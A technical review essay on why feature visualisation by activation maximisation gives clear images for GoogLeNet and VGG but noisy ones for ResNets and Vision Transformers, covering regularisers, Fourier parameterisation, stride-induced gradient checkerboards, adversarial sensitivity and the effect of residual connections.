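# Scaling feature visualisation from VGG-era networks to ResNets and Vision Transformers

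## Feature visualisation and the three kinds of network

Feature visualisation uses generated images to study a trained neural network. A researcher picks one part of an image-recognition network, such as a single artificial neuron, and a computer gradually adjusts an image until that part responds strongly. The finished image gives a viewer some idea of what the part responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur or a dog's head. It can also reveal mistakes. When Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made images for the class "dumbbell" in *Inceptionism*, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers suspected that the network's training images never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it.

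The clearest pictures came from convolutional networks of the mid-2010s. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows curved fur, the tops of dogs' heads and several kinds of ball, all obtained from GoogLeNet, a Google network that set a record in a 2014 image-recognition contest. The same procedure on a ResNet or a Vision Transformer (ViT), two later designs, often returns fine-grained noise or one fragment of an object repeated across the frame. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reported that it fails on such networks no matter how many of the usual random transformations are added. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still reported repetitive, hard-to-read patterns from a ResNet-50 and a large ViT.

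Some researchers have had better results. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe visualisations from a 50-layer ResNet that show red-and-black spots for the class "ladybug" and orange-and-black wings for "monarch butterfly", with vaguer versions of the same motifs from a ViT. These classes are easy because colour and texture are almost enough to identify them. Still, the failure is a matter of degree, and understanding its cause requires knowing what the procedure does.

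### Activation maximisation

The usual procedure, activation maximisation, goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Training a network means changing its weights while the images stay fixed. Activation maximisation does the reverse: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Write $x$ for the image, $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit (the number that this unit outputs when the network processes $x$), and $R(x)$ for a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The aim is to find

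$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

A single step runs like this. The computer feeds the current image, at first random noise, through the network and records $a(x)$. Backpropagation, the routine that also computes gradients during training, then works back from the unit to the pixels and yields the derivative of the activation with respect to every colour value in the image. For CaffeNet, a network in many early examples, the image has 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so there are 154,587 derivatives. Each gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the activation, and how steeply. The computer works out the derivatives of the penalty too, and moves the whole image a short distance $\epsilon$ along the difference:

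$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \left( \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \lambda \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t} \right)$$

If a pixel has the value 0.5 and the penalty is the sum of squared pixel values, the penalty's derivative at that pixel is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the activation's derivative there is 0.8 and both $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ are 0.1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1 × 1.0) = 0.57. The same step updates all the other pixel values. Because the gradient is different at the new image, the computer recalculates it and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The process ends near a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, though better images may exist elsewhere.

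The penalty is there because optimising without it gives bad pictures. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image made by maximising CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output with no penalty. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but it looks like coloured static to a person. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. In both cases, an optimiser has found fine patterns that change the network's output but mean nothing to a human viewer.

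In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) were, by their own account, the first to apply the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The version they used had 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. They penalised only the sum of the squared pixel values. They started from an image of zeros instead of noise and added the average training image to the result. The pictures were recognisable, though each one mixed several aspects of its class.

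### What to maximise

The activation $a(x)$ can stand for quite different things. In a convolutional network, a layer applies each of its filters at every position of a grid, and the outputs of one filter over the whole grid form a channel. Olah and colleagues list five objectives, with $x, y$ for the position in the grid, $z$ for the channel and $k$ for the class:

| Objective | What the optimiser raises |
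|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel at one position, `layer[x, y, z]` |
| Channel | One channel at all positions, `layer[:, :, z]` |
| Layer, or "DeepDream" | The squares of all activations in a layer |
| Class logit | The score of class $k$ before the softmax |
| Class probability | The same class after the softmax |

A unit can also be a direction, that is, a weighted combination of channels.

The choice between a neuron objective and a channel objective affects how the image looks, regardless of what the network has learned. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) used the central neuron of the grid for the neuron objective and the channel's average for the channel objective. On a 34-layer ResNet, the channel images looked better but changed with the experimental settings. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) points out that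 under the channel objective some neuron is roughly centred on every pixel, so the image fills with copies of whatever the channel responds to. Repetition in a channel image therefore does not prove that anything went wrong.

For whole classes, most researchers maximise the logit. The softmax turns the scores $S$ of all classes into probabilities,

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

and a probability can rise without any rise in its own score. Suppose that one class out of 1,000 has a score of 5 and the other 999 have 0. Its probability is about 13%. Push the others down to −5 and the probability climbs to about 96%, although the image contains no more evidence for the class than before. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for using the scores, and when they tried probabilities the results were visually weak.

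Olah and colleagues had the same experience but were less sure of the explanation. They suggested that the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. They tried a reformulation that makes the optimisation more tractable in work on adversarial examples, but it seemed no better than raw probabilities, which is weak evidence against their suggestion. Probabilities also have an advantage over logits. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made for the "hartebeest" logit will probably excite "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike, whereas maximising the probability favours the features that distinguish the hartebeest. Olah and colleagues thought that probability can be a very principled objective if the image is constrained strongly enough.

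### From VGG to the Vision Transformer

VGG, GoogLeNet and the ResNets are convolutional networks. They slide small filters over the image, feed the resulting channels to further filters, and shrink the grid along the way so that later filters cover more of the image.

VGG-16, from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, is the simplest of the three. It has thirteen convolutional layers with filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Five pooling layers each halve the grid's width and height by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. At the last pooling layer, one step on the grid corresponds to 32 pixels of the original image, according to the layer table in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015).

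GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is deeper and less regular. Its blocks apply filters of several sizes in parallel and stack the outputs. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2015) cites multi-scale processing as one of the ideas behind the design.

ResNet-50 has 50 layers with weights, most of them in sixteen blocks of three convolutions. A residual connection adds each block's input to its output. If the convolutions compute $F(h)$ from an input $h$, the next block receives $h + F(h)$, with $h$ resized first where the grid size changes. Most of the shrinking happens in strided convolutions, whose filters move two positions at a time. At the end, ResNet-50, like GoogLeNet, averages each channel over the remaining grid and computes the class logits from those averages. Several copies of a fragment typical of a class can therefore raise its logit more than one copy does,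 which is a second, benign source of repetition.

A ViT uses sliding filters only in its first step. ViT-B/16 cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token. Many ViTs add another vector, the CLS token, which the network uses at the end to predict the class. In ViT-B/16, the tokens then pass through twelve blocks. In each block, attention first gives every token a weighted mixture of information from all tokens, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) describes this layer as expanding the 768 numbers to 3,072, applying a non-linear function and compressing the result back to 768. Residual connections run around both the attention and the feed-forward layer. The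 number of patches stays the same throughout, and a patch in one corner can affect a patch in the opposite corner from the first block on.

Parameter count does not explain why features are harder to visualise in some networks than in others. VGG-16, the easiest of the three, has about 138 million parameters, while ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have roughly 26 million and 86 million.

### The recipe of 2017

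Between 2009 and 2017, most papers on feature visualisation contributed a new way of keeping the image natural. Olah and colleagues arranged these methods on a scale from weak to strong regularisation. At the weak end, the optimiser is unconstrained and produces noise. Penalties on fine detail come next, followed by random transformations of the image and then learned priors, usually generator networks that can produce only realistic pictures. At the strong end, the researcher searches real photographs for those that activate the unit most, instead of synthesising an image.

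Stronger regularisation produces more realistic images, but it becomes harder to tell what activated the unit. A photograph of a bird on a branch may excite a unit strongly without showing whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. With a learned prior, some of what appears may come from the generator. An image built from scratch contains mainly what raised the activation. The 2017 recipe stays on the weaker half of the scale, and its ingredients are older than the article that popularised it.

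**Penalties on fine detail.** Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{u,v} \Big( (x_{v,u+1} - x_{v,u})^2 + (x_{v+1,u} - x_{v,u})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}$$

With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 2 per pixel for a checkerboard of zeros and ones, and 0.0001 per pixel for a smooth ramp from 0 to 1 across a hundred pixels. The standard choice, $\beta = 1$, left isolated spikes in the images, so the paper uses 2 despite some blur.

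Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Each blur removes some fine detail, so only the detail that the gradient keeps restoring survives. Both methods also weaken edges, which are fine detail too. A bilateral filter helps somewhat because it smooths within regions but preserves the edges between them. Accounts differ on who introduced blurring. Olah and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on fooling networks, while *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) credits Yosinski and colleagues, whose *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers to get clearer images.

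**Transformation robustness** methods shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. This favours patterns such as an eye or a wheel, which still excite the unit after a shift of a few pixels, over patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the network's grid. Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced the random shifts, called jitter. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted jitter with shifts of up to a quarter of the step between grid positions, and suggested that it helps by counterbalancing the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers. Jitter gave their "tree frog" image from AlexNet, an earlier convolutional network, larger and crisper structures.

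**Fourier parameterisation.** This was the main technical novelty of 2017. Any image is a sum of waves, slow ones for broad areas of light and dark and fast ones for fine texture. The optimiser can adjust the coefficients of those waves instead of the pixels. In the notation of Fel and colleagues, with $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the inverse Fourier transform, $z$ for the coefficients, $w$ for a fixed set of weights and $\tau$ for a random transformation,

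$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z))\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each coefficient is multiplied by its own weight. The weights fall as frequency rises, roughly as in natural photographs. In *Feature visualization*, a third-party port of the code, the weight is one divided by the frequency, with a floor to avoid division by zero. A wave with a hundred cycles across the image therefore has a hundredth the weight of a wave with one cycle.

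By the chain rule, the gradient for each coefficient is multiplied by $w$ on the way back from the image, and the resulting change is multiplied by $w$ again on the way forward. Under plain gradient ascent, the wave with a hundred cycles therefore moves ten thousand times more slowly for the same gradient in the image. Adam, the optimiser that Olah and colleagues used, makes the steps for all coefficients about the same size, which leaves one factor of $w$ and a ratio of about a hundred. With either method, the broad layout forms first, and fine texture appears only where the gradient consistently points towards it.

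In optimisation this kind of change is called preconditioning. It changes each optimum's basin of attraction, the region of starting points from which the climb ends there, but not the set of optima. No weight is zero, so every image still corresponds to some set of coefficients, and wherever the gradient vanishes for the coefficients it also vanishes for the pixels. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives a toy example in which two numbers, $p$ and $q$, are each adjusted to minimise $(z^2 - 1)^2$, which has its lowest points at 1 and −1. From random starts the pair is as likely to end with opposite signs as with equal ones. If we write $p = s + b$ and $q = s + c$, with a shared part $s$, all four solutions still exist, but every change to $s$ moves both numbers the same way, so more starting points lead to equal signs. Similarly, changing the coefficient of a slow wave moves a whole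 region of pixels the same way.

The weights matter more here than the Fourier transform. An unweighted transform only rotates the coordinate axes, which does not change the path of plain gradient ascent, apart from the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi write their version without weights and claim that the Fourier form itself suppresses noise. The formula as written cannot do that, so the random shifts, scalings and rotations in the same algorithm probably contributed more to their ResNet pictures.

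Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they could say little about why their version worked. Their images were still improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that ordinary ascent is merely slow and might eventually reach the same result. Yet the parameterisation still seemed to reduce the noise with every other regulariser switched off.

**Colour decorrelation.** In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation on the training images and had the optimiser work in colour coordinates that remove it. In the ported code's matrix, the first coordinate changes all three colours almost equally, so it controls brightness. The second moves red and blue in opposite directions, and the third moves green opposite to the other two. Both change the colours by much smaller amounts,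 so a step of a given size changes brightness far more than hue.

The full recipe ran for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the code padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and then cropped off the padding.

### GoogLeNet, not VGG

The published settings for this recipe list six operations, four of them random. The article's well-known pictures show GoogLeNet, and its appendix covers every channel of that network. *Inceptionism* also takes its name from GoogLeNet's architecture. Later papers, however, often describe the recipe as one that worked on VGG and then stopped working. Fel and colleagues, for example, write of "models like VGG" and of "no less than a dozen transformations".

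Mahendran and Vedaldi found feathers and rough frog skin in the class images of VGG-16, larger and more detailed than in AlexNet's, but the objects came out "fragmented and scrambled" across the networks they tried. For many intermediate channels of VGG-M, a smaller relative, they could not tell what the pattern showed. Almost everyone used VGG for style transfer, which repaints one image in the manner of another, because other networks gave poor results. The confusion may have begun there. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that the weighted Fourier form made style transfer work on a network that had not produced appealing results without it.

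The recipe worked on GoogLeNet even though that network is deeper than VGG-16, has parallel branches, and shrinks its grid with strided convolutions as well as pooling, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A ResNet differs from GoogLeNet in its residual connections and greater depth, among other things, and a ViT differs from GoogLeNet in nearly every respect.

The recipe is no longer the best available method, but its parts remain in everyday use. *SALVE* (2025) uses a squared-pixel penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise directions found inside an image classifier by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few learned directions. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the Fourier parameterisation with decorrelated colours to a 40-layer video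 transformer and a model that predicts brain activity from it. They got small oriented edges for the primary visual cortex and face-like features for the brain area that responds to faces. Their main images were grey, because in colour the optimiser added fine adversarial texture. They also optimised a spectrum of only 64 by 64 entries for an image 256 pixels wide, so the optimiser could not reach three-quarters of the frequency range along each axis.

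## Where high-frequency noise in the image comes from

Activation maximisation changes an image only along the gradient, so any noise that builds up during optimisation must come through the gradient. *Feature Visualization* traces an important part of this noise to checkerboard patterns that strided convolutions and pooling create in the gradient, though Olah and colleagues admitted that they did not fully understand the noise. GoogLeNet has both kinds of layer and VGG has pooling, yet both produce better images than ResNets and ViTs do. The gradient could explain this difference only if it were noisier in ResNets and ViTs, or if its noise degraded their images more.

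### Strides and checkerboards

On the forward pass, a convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of the inputs under its filter. On the backward pass, each input's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the outputs it contributed to, using the same weights. With a stride of 1, all inputs away from the edges contribute to the same number of outputs, but with a stride of 2, some usually contribute to more outputs than others.

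A one-dimensional filter three positions wide with stride 2 covers positions 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Away from the edge, odd positions contribute to two outputs and even positions to one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so with a 3×3 filter the four positions in each repeating 2×2 cell contribute to 1, 2, 2 and 4 outputs. If all the weights and incoming gradients were equal, some positions would get four times the gradient of others. With weights of random sign, the sums partly cancel and the typical ratio is about two. A network could learn weights that balance this out, but according to *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), networks rarely do so completely.

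The extreme case is a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2, which reads one position in each cell and skips the other three, so only one position in four gets any gradient from it. ResNets use these layers on the shortcuts that resize a block's input. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) reports that they add noise when gradient descent reconstructs an image from a ResNet's activations. In most current versions of ResNet-50, the skipped positions still get gradient from the main branch, which shrinks the grid with a 3×3 convolution that reaches all four positions. The original design used a 1×1 convolution there too, so three-quarters of the positions got no gradient from either branch.

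| Layer | Times it passes gradient to each position of a 2×2 cell | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 9, 12, 12, 16 | First layer of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 |
| 3×3 convolution, stride 2 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | Main branch of later ResNet-50 blocks |
| 1×1 convolution, stride 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ResNet-50 shortcuts |
| 2×2 max pooling, stride 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, in an order that depends on the image | VGG-16 |
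| 16×16 convolution, stride 16 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Patch embedding of ViT-B/16 |

The 7×7 convolution matters most for fine noise because it is the last layer the gradient crosses before reaching the pixels. Its counts differ by less than a factor of two, and GoogLeNet starts with the same layer. ResNet-50's strided shortcuts sit deeper, where neighbouring grid positions are 4, 8 or 16 pixels apart, so their patterns repeat every 8, 16 or 32 pixels. VGG's first pooling layer drops three of every four positions at full resolution. Judging by these counts alone, VGG should be among the noisiest networks.

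Two features of VGG may protect it from checkerboard noise. Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest of the four values in each window, and the position of that value changes as the image changes, so noise doesn't build up on a fixed grid. VGG also has two stride-1 3×3 convolutions between its first pooling layer and the pixels, which spread the gradient from each surviving position over 5×5 pixels. Odena and colleagues found that stride-1 convolutions dampen checkerboards well when a network generates images, and the backward pass is the same operation. They also noticed a less organised high-frequency pattern alongside the regular checkerboards in DeepDream images, and believed that max pooling caused it.

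The gradient can be uneven even when a filter uses every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that crosses a 16×16 image in steps of 2, using every pixel exactly once. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each 2×2 block and 1 at the other three, because each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights.

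These patterns do appear in finished images. Odena and colleagues used the gradient from a second network to train an image generator that had no bias for or against checkerboards. When the second network's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images showed a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. When that layer was an ordinary convolution instead, the pattern was very mild. This is good evidence that strides can cause noise in an image, but the experiment did not measure how much of the noise in a ResNet's visualisations they cause.

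In a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50, Herdt and colleagues replaced every downsampling convolution except the first with bilinear downsampling between two newly trained convolutions. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and its gradient-based maps became smoother. However, they computed those maps at hidden layers and did not change the layer nearest the pixels, so an optimised image might improve less.

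### Patch borders in a Vision Transformer

The first layer of ViT-B/16 is a convolution whose filter and stride are both 16 pixels wide, so each pixel belongs to exactly one patch. Write $x_p$ for the 768 colour values of patch $p$ (16 × 16 × 3), $E$ for the embedding matrix that all patches share, and $g_p$ for the gradient at that patch's token. Then

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_p} = E^\top g_p$$

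This formula does not link a patch to its neighbours. Two adjacent pixels on either side of a patch border get their gradients from different tokens, through weights for opposite edges of the patch. In a convolutional network with overlapping filters, adjacent pixels feed into many of the same outputs. Attention lets patches influence one another, so neighbouring tokens may have similar gradients. But this only makes their 16×16 tiles similar, and the right edge of one tile need not match the left edge of the next.

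This patch-border effect is a deduction from the architecture, and it could be small. In a row of 224 pixels, only 13 of the 223 steps between neighbouring pixels (about 6%) cross a border. Borders could produce a visible grid, but they cannot produce the noise inside each patch, which depends on how rough the patterns stored in $E$ are and on how the token gradients combine them. Random shifts should also reduce the grid, since any shift that is not a multiple of 16 pixels moves the borders relative to the image.

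### Measured gradients

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) recorded the gradient at every layer of VGG-16 and of ResNet50V2, a later variant of ResNet-50. For each layer, they averaged the gradient's Fourier amplitudes over all orientations and fitted a straight line to the result. A flatter line means the gradient has more high-frequency content. In both networks, the line became flatter each time the gradient crossed a layer that shrinks the grid. Untrained networks behaved much the same way, so the effect does not depend on what a network has learned. Average pooling reduced the effect because it divides the gradient equally among the positions it pools.

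The jumps are hard to interpret because the grids before and after a downsampling layer differ in size and, as Muzellec and colleagues warn, their slopes are not comparable. Comparing max pooling with average pooling at the same point avoids this problem, but in the ResNet with average pooling, the strided convolutions had also been removed, so the test does not show that max pooling caused the noise. In the cleaner VGG-16 comparison, max pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency content than with a stride of 2, but a stride of 4 added no more than a stride of 2.

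Between the shrinking layers, the two networks differed. VGG's convolutions made the gradient smoother again, whereas in the ResNet the slope stayed roughly constant. A plausible reason is the residual connection. If a block computes $h + F(h)$ and the gradient at its output is $g$, the gradient at its input is

$$g + J_F^\top g$$

where $J_F$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$. The first term is an exact copy of $g$, so any grid pattern in it passes through unchanged, while in VGG every pattern has to go through 3×3 convolutions. Two of the three convolutions in a ResNet-50 block are also 1×1, and these cannot smooth anything across positions. The difference in slopes is a measurement, but this explanation of it is a conjecture.

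Residual connections reduce another kind of noise. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. In an untrained plain network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$ for a neuron $L$ layers from the output, which is less than one in a million at 20 layers. Residual connections alone raise it to $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.3% at 20 layers. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard range, it falls only as

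$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{L}}$$

where $\beta$ scales what each block adds. For a residual network of 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and of 0.1 with $\beta = 1$. The proofs cover fully connected networks, but Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same contrast in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

This matters for activation maximisation because each step produces a new image, and steps in unrelated directions do not add up. Gradient ascent should therefore be easier on a ResNet than on an equally deep plain network, at least before training. But the result only covers how the gradient changes between inputs, so it does not rule out noise between neighbouring pixels. A gradient could contain the same checkerboard pattern for every input and still add noise to the image.

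In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) measured what share of the input gradient's spectrum lies in the upper half of the frequency range, using log amplitudes so that strong low frequencies would not hide the rest. A flat spectrum would score about 0.5. ResNet-50 scored 0.55 and ViT-B/16 scored 0.37. Muzellec and colleagues found indirect evidence of the same difference. Removing high frequencies from the gradient improved their explanations of a ViT's decisions less than it improved those for convolutional networks. They attribute this to transformers lacking max pooling and strides, although the patch embedding is itself a strided layer.

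The ViT therefore has a smoother gradient than ResNet-50, but the 2017 recipe fails on it too. Noisier gradients cannot be the whole explanation, unless the gradient changes during optimisation. That is possible, since Jiang and Chen measured gradients on photographs, while the optimiser spends most of its time on images that look nothing like photographs. Their ImageNet networks also do not include VGG, so the scores do not compare all three designs.

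### The spectrum of the finished images

Fel and colleagues measured the frequency content of the images instead of the gradient. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they used the Fourier parameterisation to make ten images that maximise the class logit of a ViT. They then averaged the amplitude at each frequency over all these images, and separately over the photographs in the ImageNet training set. The optimised images had much more energy at high frequencies than the photographs, so the noise is systematic rather than the result of a few difficult classes.

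The evidence for a contrast with older networks is much weaker. Fel and colleagues say in one sentence that they did not observe the excess in VGG or in LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and they give no plot or figure for either. Their published comparison does not include a ResNet spectrum. It also cannot settle the patch-border question, because a regular grid of borders would produce separate peaks at multiples of 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image, and they describe only a general excess.

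They suggest that the weights favouring low frequencies stop working when a network is too deep, so that high frequencies "eventually come through". This is a conjecture, and since the recipe works on GoogLeNet, it is doubtful that depth alone is the cause. The weights slow fine waves by the same factor in every network, but the gradient can push a wave in one direction more steadily in some networks than in others. If the broad layout settles early while the gradient for the fine waves stays consistent, the fine waves will catch up, and running the optimiser for longer will make the picture worse.

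### Noise and adversarial examples

A checkerboard gradient is not a calculation error. Backpropagation computes exact derivatives, and a larger derivative at every fourth pixel means that the network really is more sensitive there. An adversarial attack uses the same sensitivity. To first order, a small change $\delta$ to an image changes the activation by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the derivative for colour value $i$. If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the best attack moves each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign, and the gain is

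$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the derivatives of a class score with respect to these values have an average size of 0.001, moving every value by eight of its 256 levels in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 4.7. This change is hard to see, but it is often enough to change the predicted class. Activation maximisation without a regulariser does not limit the total change in this way.

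Because the gains add up over all frequencies, the optimiser benefits from fine noise even when the noise has little to do with what the network normally detects. Muzellec and colleagues tested how well the gradient predicts a network's output after a small change to the image. Removing the high frequencies from the gradient barely worsened the predictions. Those frequencies therefore had little effect for the changes tested, though they matter a great deal when the change follows the gradient itself.

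Odena and colleagues wondered whether uneven gradients make adversarial examples worse, since a few pixels then have an outsized effect, but they did not investigate this. The answer depends on how the attack is limited. For example, one set of four pixels might have derivatives of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another might have 4, 0, 0 and 0. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, both sets allow the same gain. If it applies to the sum of the squared changes, the uneven set allows twice as much.

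Better evidence for the link comes from adversarially trained networks. Jiang and Chen measured an average high-frequency share of about 0.28 in the gradients of these networks, against 0.48 for standard networks. The adversarially trained group includes ResNet-50s with strides and shortcuts like those of the standard version. So strides and pooling give gradients a lot of high-frequency content by default, but training can remove much of it.

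Studies of which frequencies adversarial attacks use do not give a simple ranking of the architectures. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports that adversarial changes had to affect almost the whole frequency spectrum of a ViT's input, but less of the spectrum for a ResNet-50. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) describes an attack on the phase of an image's frequencies, which distorted mainly high frequencies for ResNet-50 and mainly low frequencies for the other networks tested. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the attacks differ, but they do not support the idea that ViTs are especially sensitive to fine detail.

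The link to adversarial examples also suggests why random transformations help only partly. Random shifts disrupt patterns that depend on the network's grid, but not a fine texture that excites the unit at any position. Fel and colleagues tested the transformations on FlexiViT, a ViT trained to work with several patch sizes, and used FID to measure how far the images were from real photographs (lower is closer). Without transformations, the Fourier method reached a logit of 12.4 and an FID of 312.5. With them, the logit fell by roughly three-quarters, to 3.22, and the FID fell to 259.0. Their own method, MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency in advance, had a lower FID of 211.0.

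The experiment compares a full set of transformations with none, rather than adding them step by step, so it cannot support the broader claim that no number of them would be enough. FID also measures noise only indirectly, because it responds to everything else that makes an image look unnatural, including repeated fragments.

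## What residual connections do to activations

Gradient noise explains at most part of the difference between older and newer networks. The activations that the optimiser targets may also differ, and the best-controlled evidence about them comes from style transfer. Like feature visualisation, style transfer alters an image by taking gradient steps through a trained classifier. It does this until the network responds to the image partly as it does to one picture (the content) and partly as it does to another (the style). Style transfer has long worked well on VGG and badly on ResNets.

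The style loss, which goes back to *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), compares Gram matrices. For each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer, the Gram matrix holds the product of their activations summed over all positions $k$, $G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$. It shows which channels are active together and how strongly, but not where. The style loss is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the new image and the style image, summed over several layers. The content loss compares activations position by position.

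### Removing the residual connections and putting them back

*Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) compared style transfer using VGG-19 and ResNet-50, with both trained and random weights. The trained ResNet transferred mostly simple colour patterns, and its images were much noisier than the VGG's. With random weights, the VGG still transferred style well, but the ResNet failed.

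Wang and colleagues then altered the random ResNet step by step. First they removed all its residual connections. The resulting network, NoResNet, produced images that looked much more like those of the random VGG than those of the random ResNet. For a second network, pseudo-VGG, they also replaced the 7×7 filters of the first layer with 3×3 filters, simplified the blocks and put max pooling between the stages. These changes improved the images further, but by a smaller amount. Adding residual connections to pseudo-VGG produced pseudo-ResVGG, which gave the worst images of all. They also added batch normalisation, 7×7 filters and 1×1 convolutions to a random VGG, but none of these degraded the images nearly as much as adding residual connections did.

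The strided convolutions in the main branch cannot be the main problem for style transfer, because NoResNet kept them and still worked far better than the ResNet. Removing the residual connections also removed the strided 1×1 shortcuts, which pass gradient to only one position in four. But pseudo-ResVGG, which needs no strided shortcuts because it shrinks its grid by max pooling between stages, also failed.

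However, all the altered networks had random weights, and Wang and colleagues judged them by eye on two examples. The results therefore show what the architecture does before training, which may differ from what it does afterwards. Deleting the residual connections from a trained ResNet would not be a fair test, since its weights depend on them.

### How a few channels come to dominate

To explain the failure, Wang and colleagues measured how evenly activations are spread within a layer. They turned the $N$ activations $F_n$ of a layer into probabilities with a softmax and computed the entropy. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

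$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_n p_n \log p_n, \qquad p_n = \frac{e^{F_n}}{\sum_m e^{F_m}}$$

An entropy of 1 means all activations are equal, and an entropy near 0 means one outweighs all the rest. In the random ResNet and in pseudo-ResVGG, the largest activation grew with depth and the entropy fell to nearly zero. In NoResNet and pseudo-VGG, activations tended to shrink with depth and the entropy stayed much higher.

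Their explanation starts from the order of operations in a ResNet block. The block adds the output of its convolutional branch, $R$, to its input and then applies a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero:

$$F^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F^{l-1} + R(F^{l-1})\big)$$

The input has already passed through the previous block's ReLU, so it is never negative. A positive branch output makes a large channel value larger, and only a large negative output can reduce it much. For example, a channel at 8 will still be at 5 or more after three blocks whose branches each change it by at most 1. In a plain network, each layer computes its output afresh, so a large value does not carry over. Wang and colleagues suspect that a branch often cannot push one channel down without pushing others up. They illustrate the pattern by following the activations at ten random positions of one style image through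 the network, but this does not establish its cause.

Low entropy would harm style transfer because a squared error depends mostly on the largest values. Suppose one channel is ten times as strong as another and both miss their targets by the same percentage. The stronger channel's diagonal entry in the Gram matrix is a hundred times as large, so its squared error is ten thousand times as large. The optimiser then reproduces the few patterns that activate the strongest channels and matches the rest poorly.

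Independent theory supports the growth of activations, but not the idea that this growth favours a few channels. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) showed that in an untrained residual network with batch normalisation, each branch adds about 1 to the variance of the activations, so the variance after $\ell$ blocks is about $\ell$. On average, it grows equally in all channels. Without normalisation, the variance doubles at every block.

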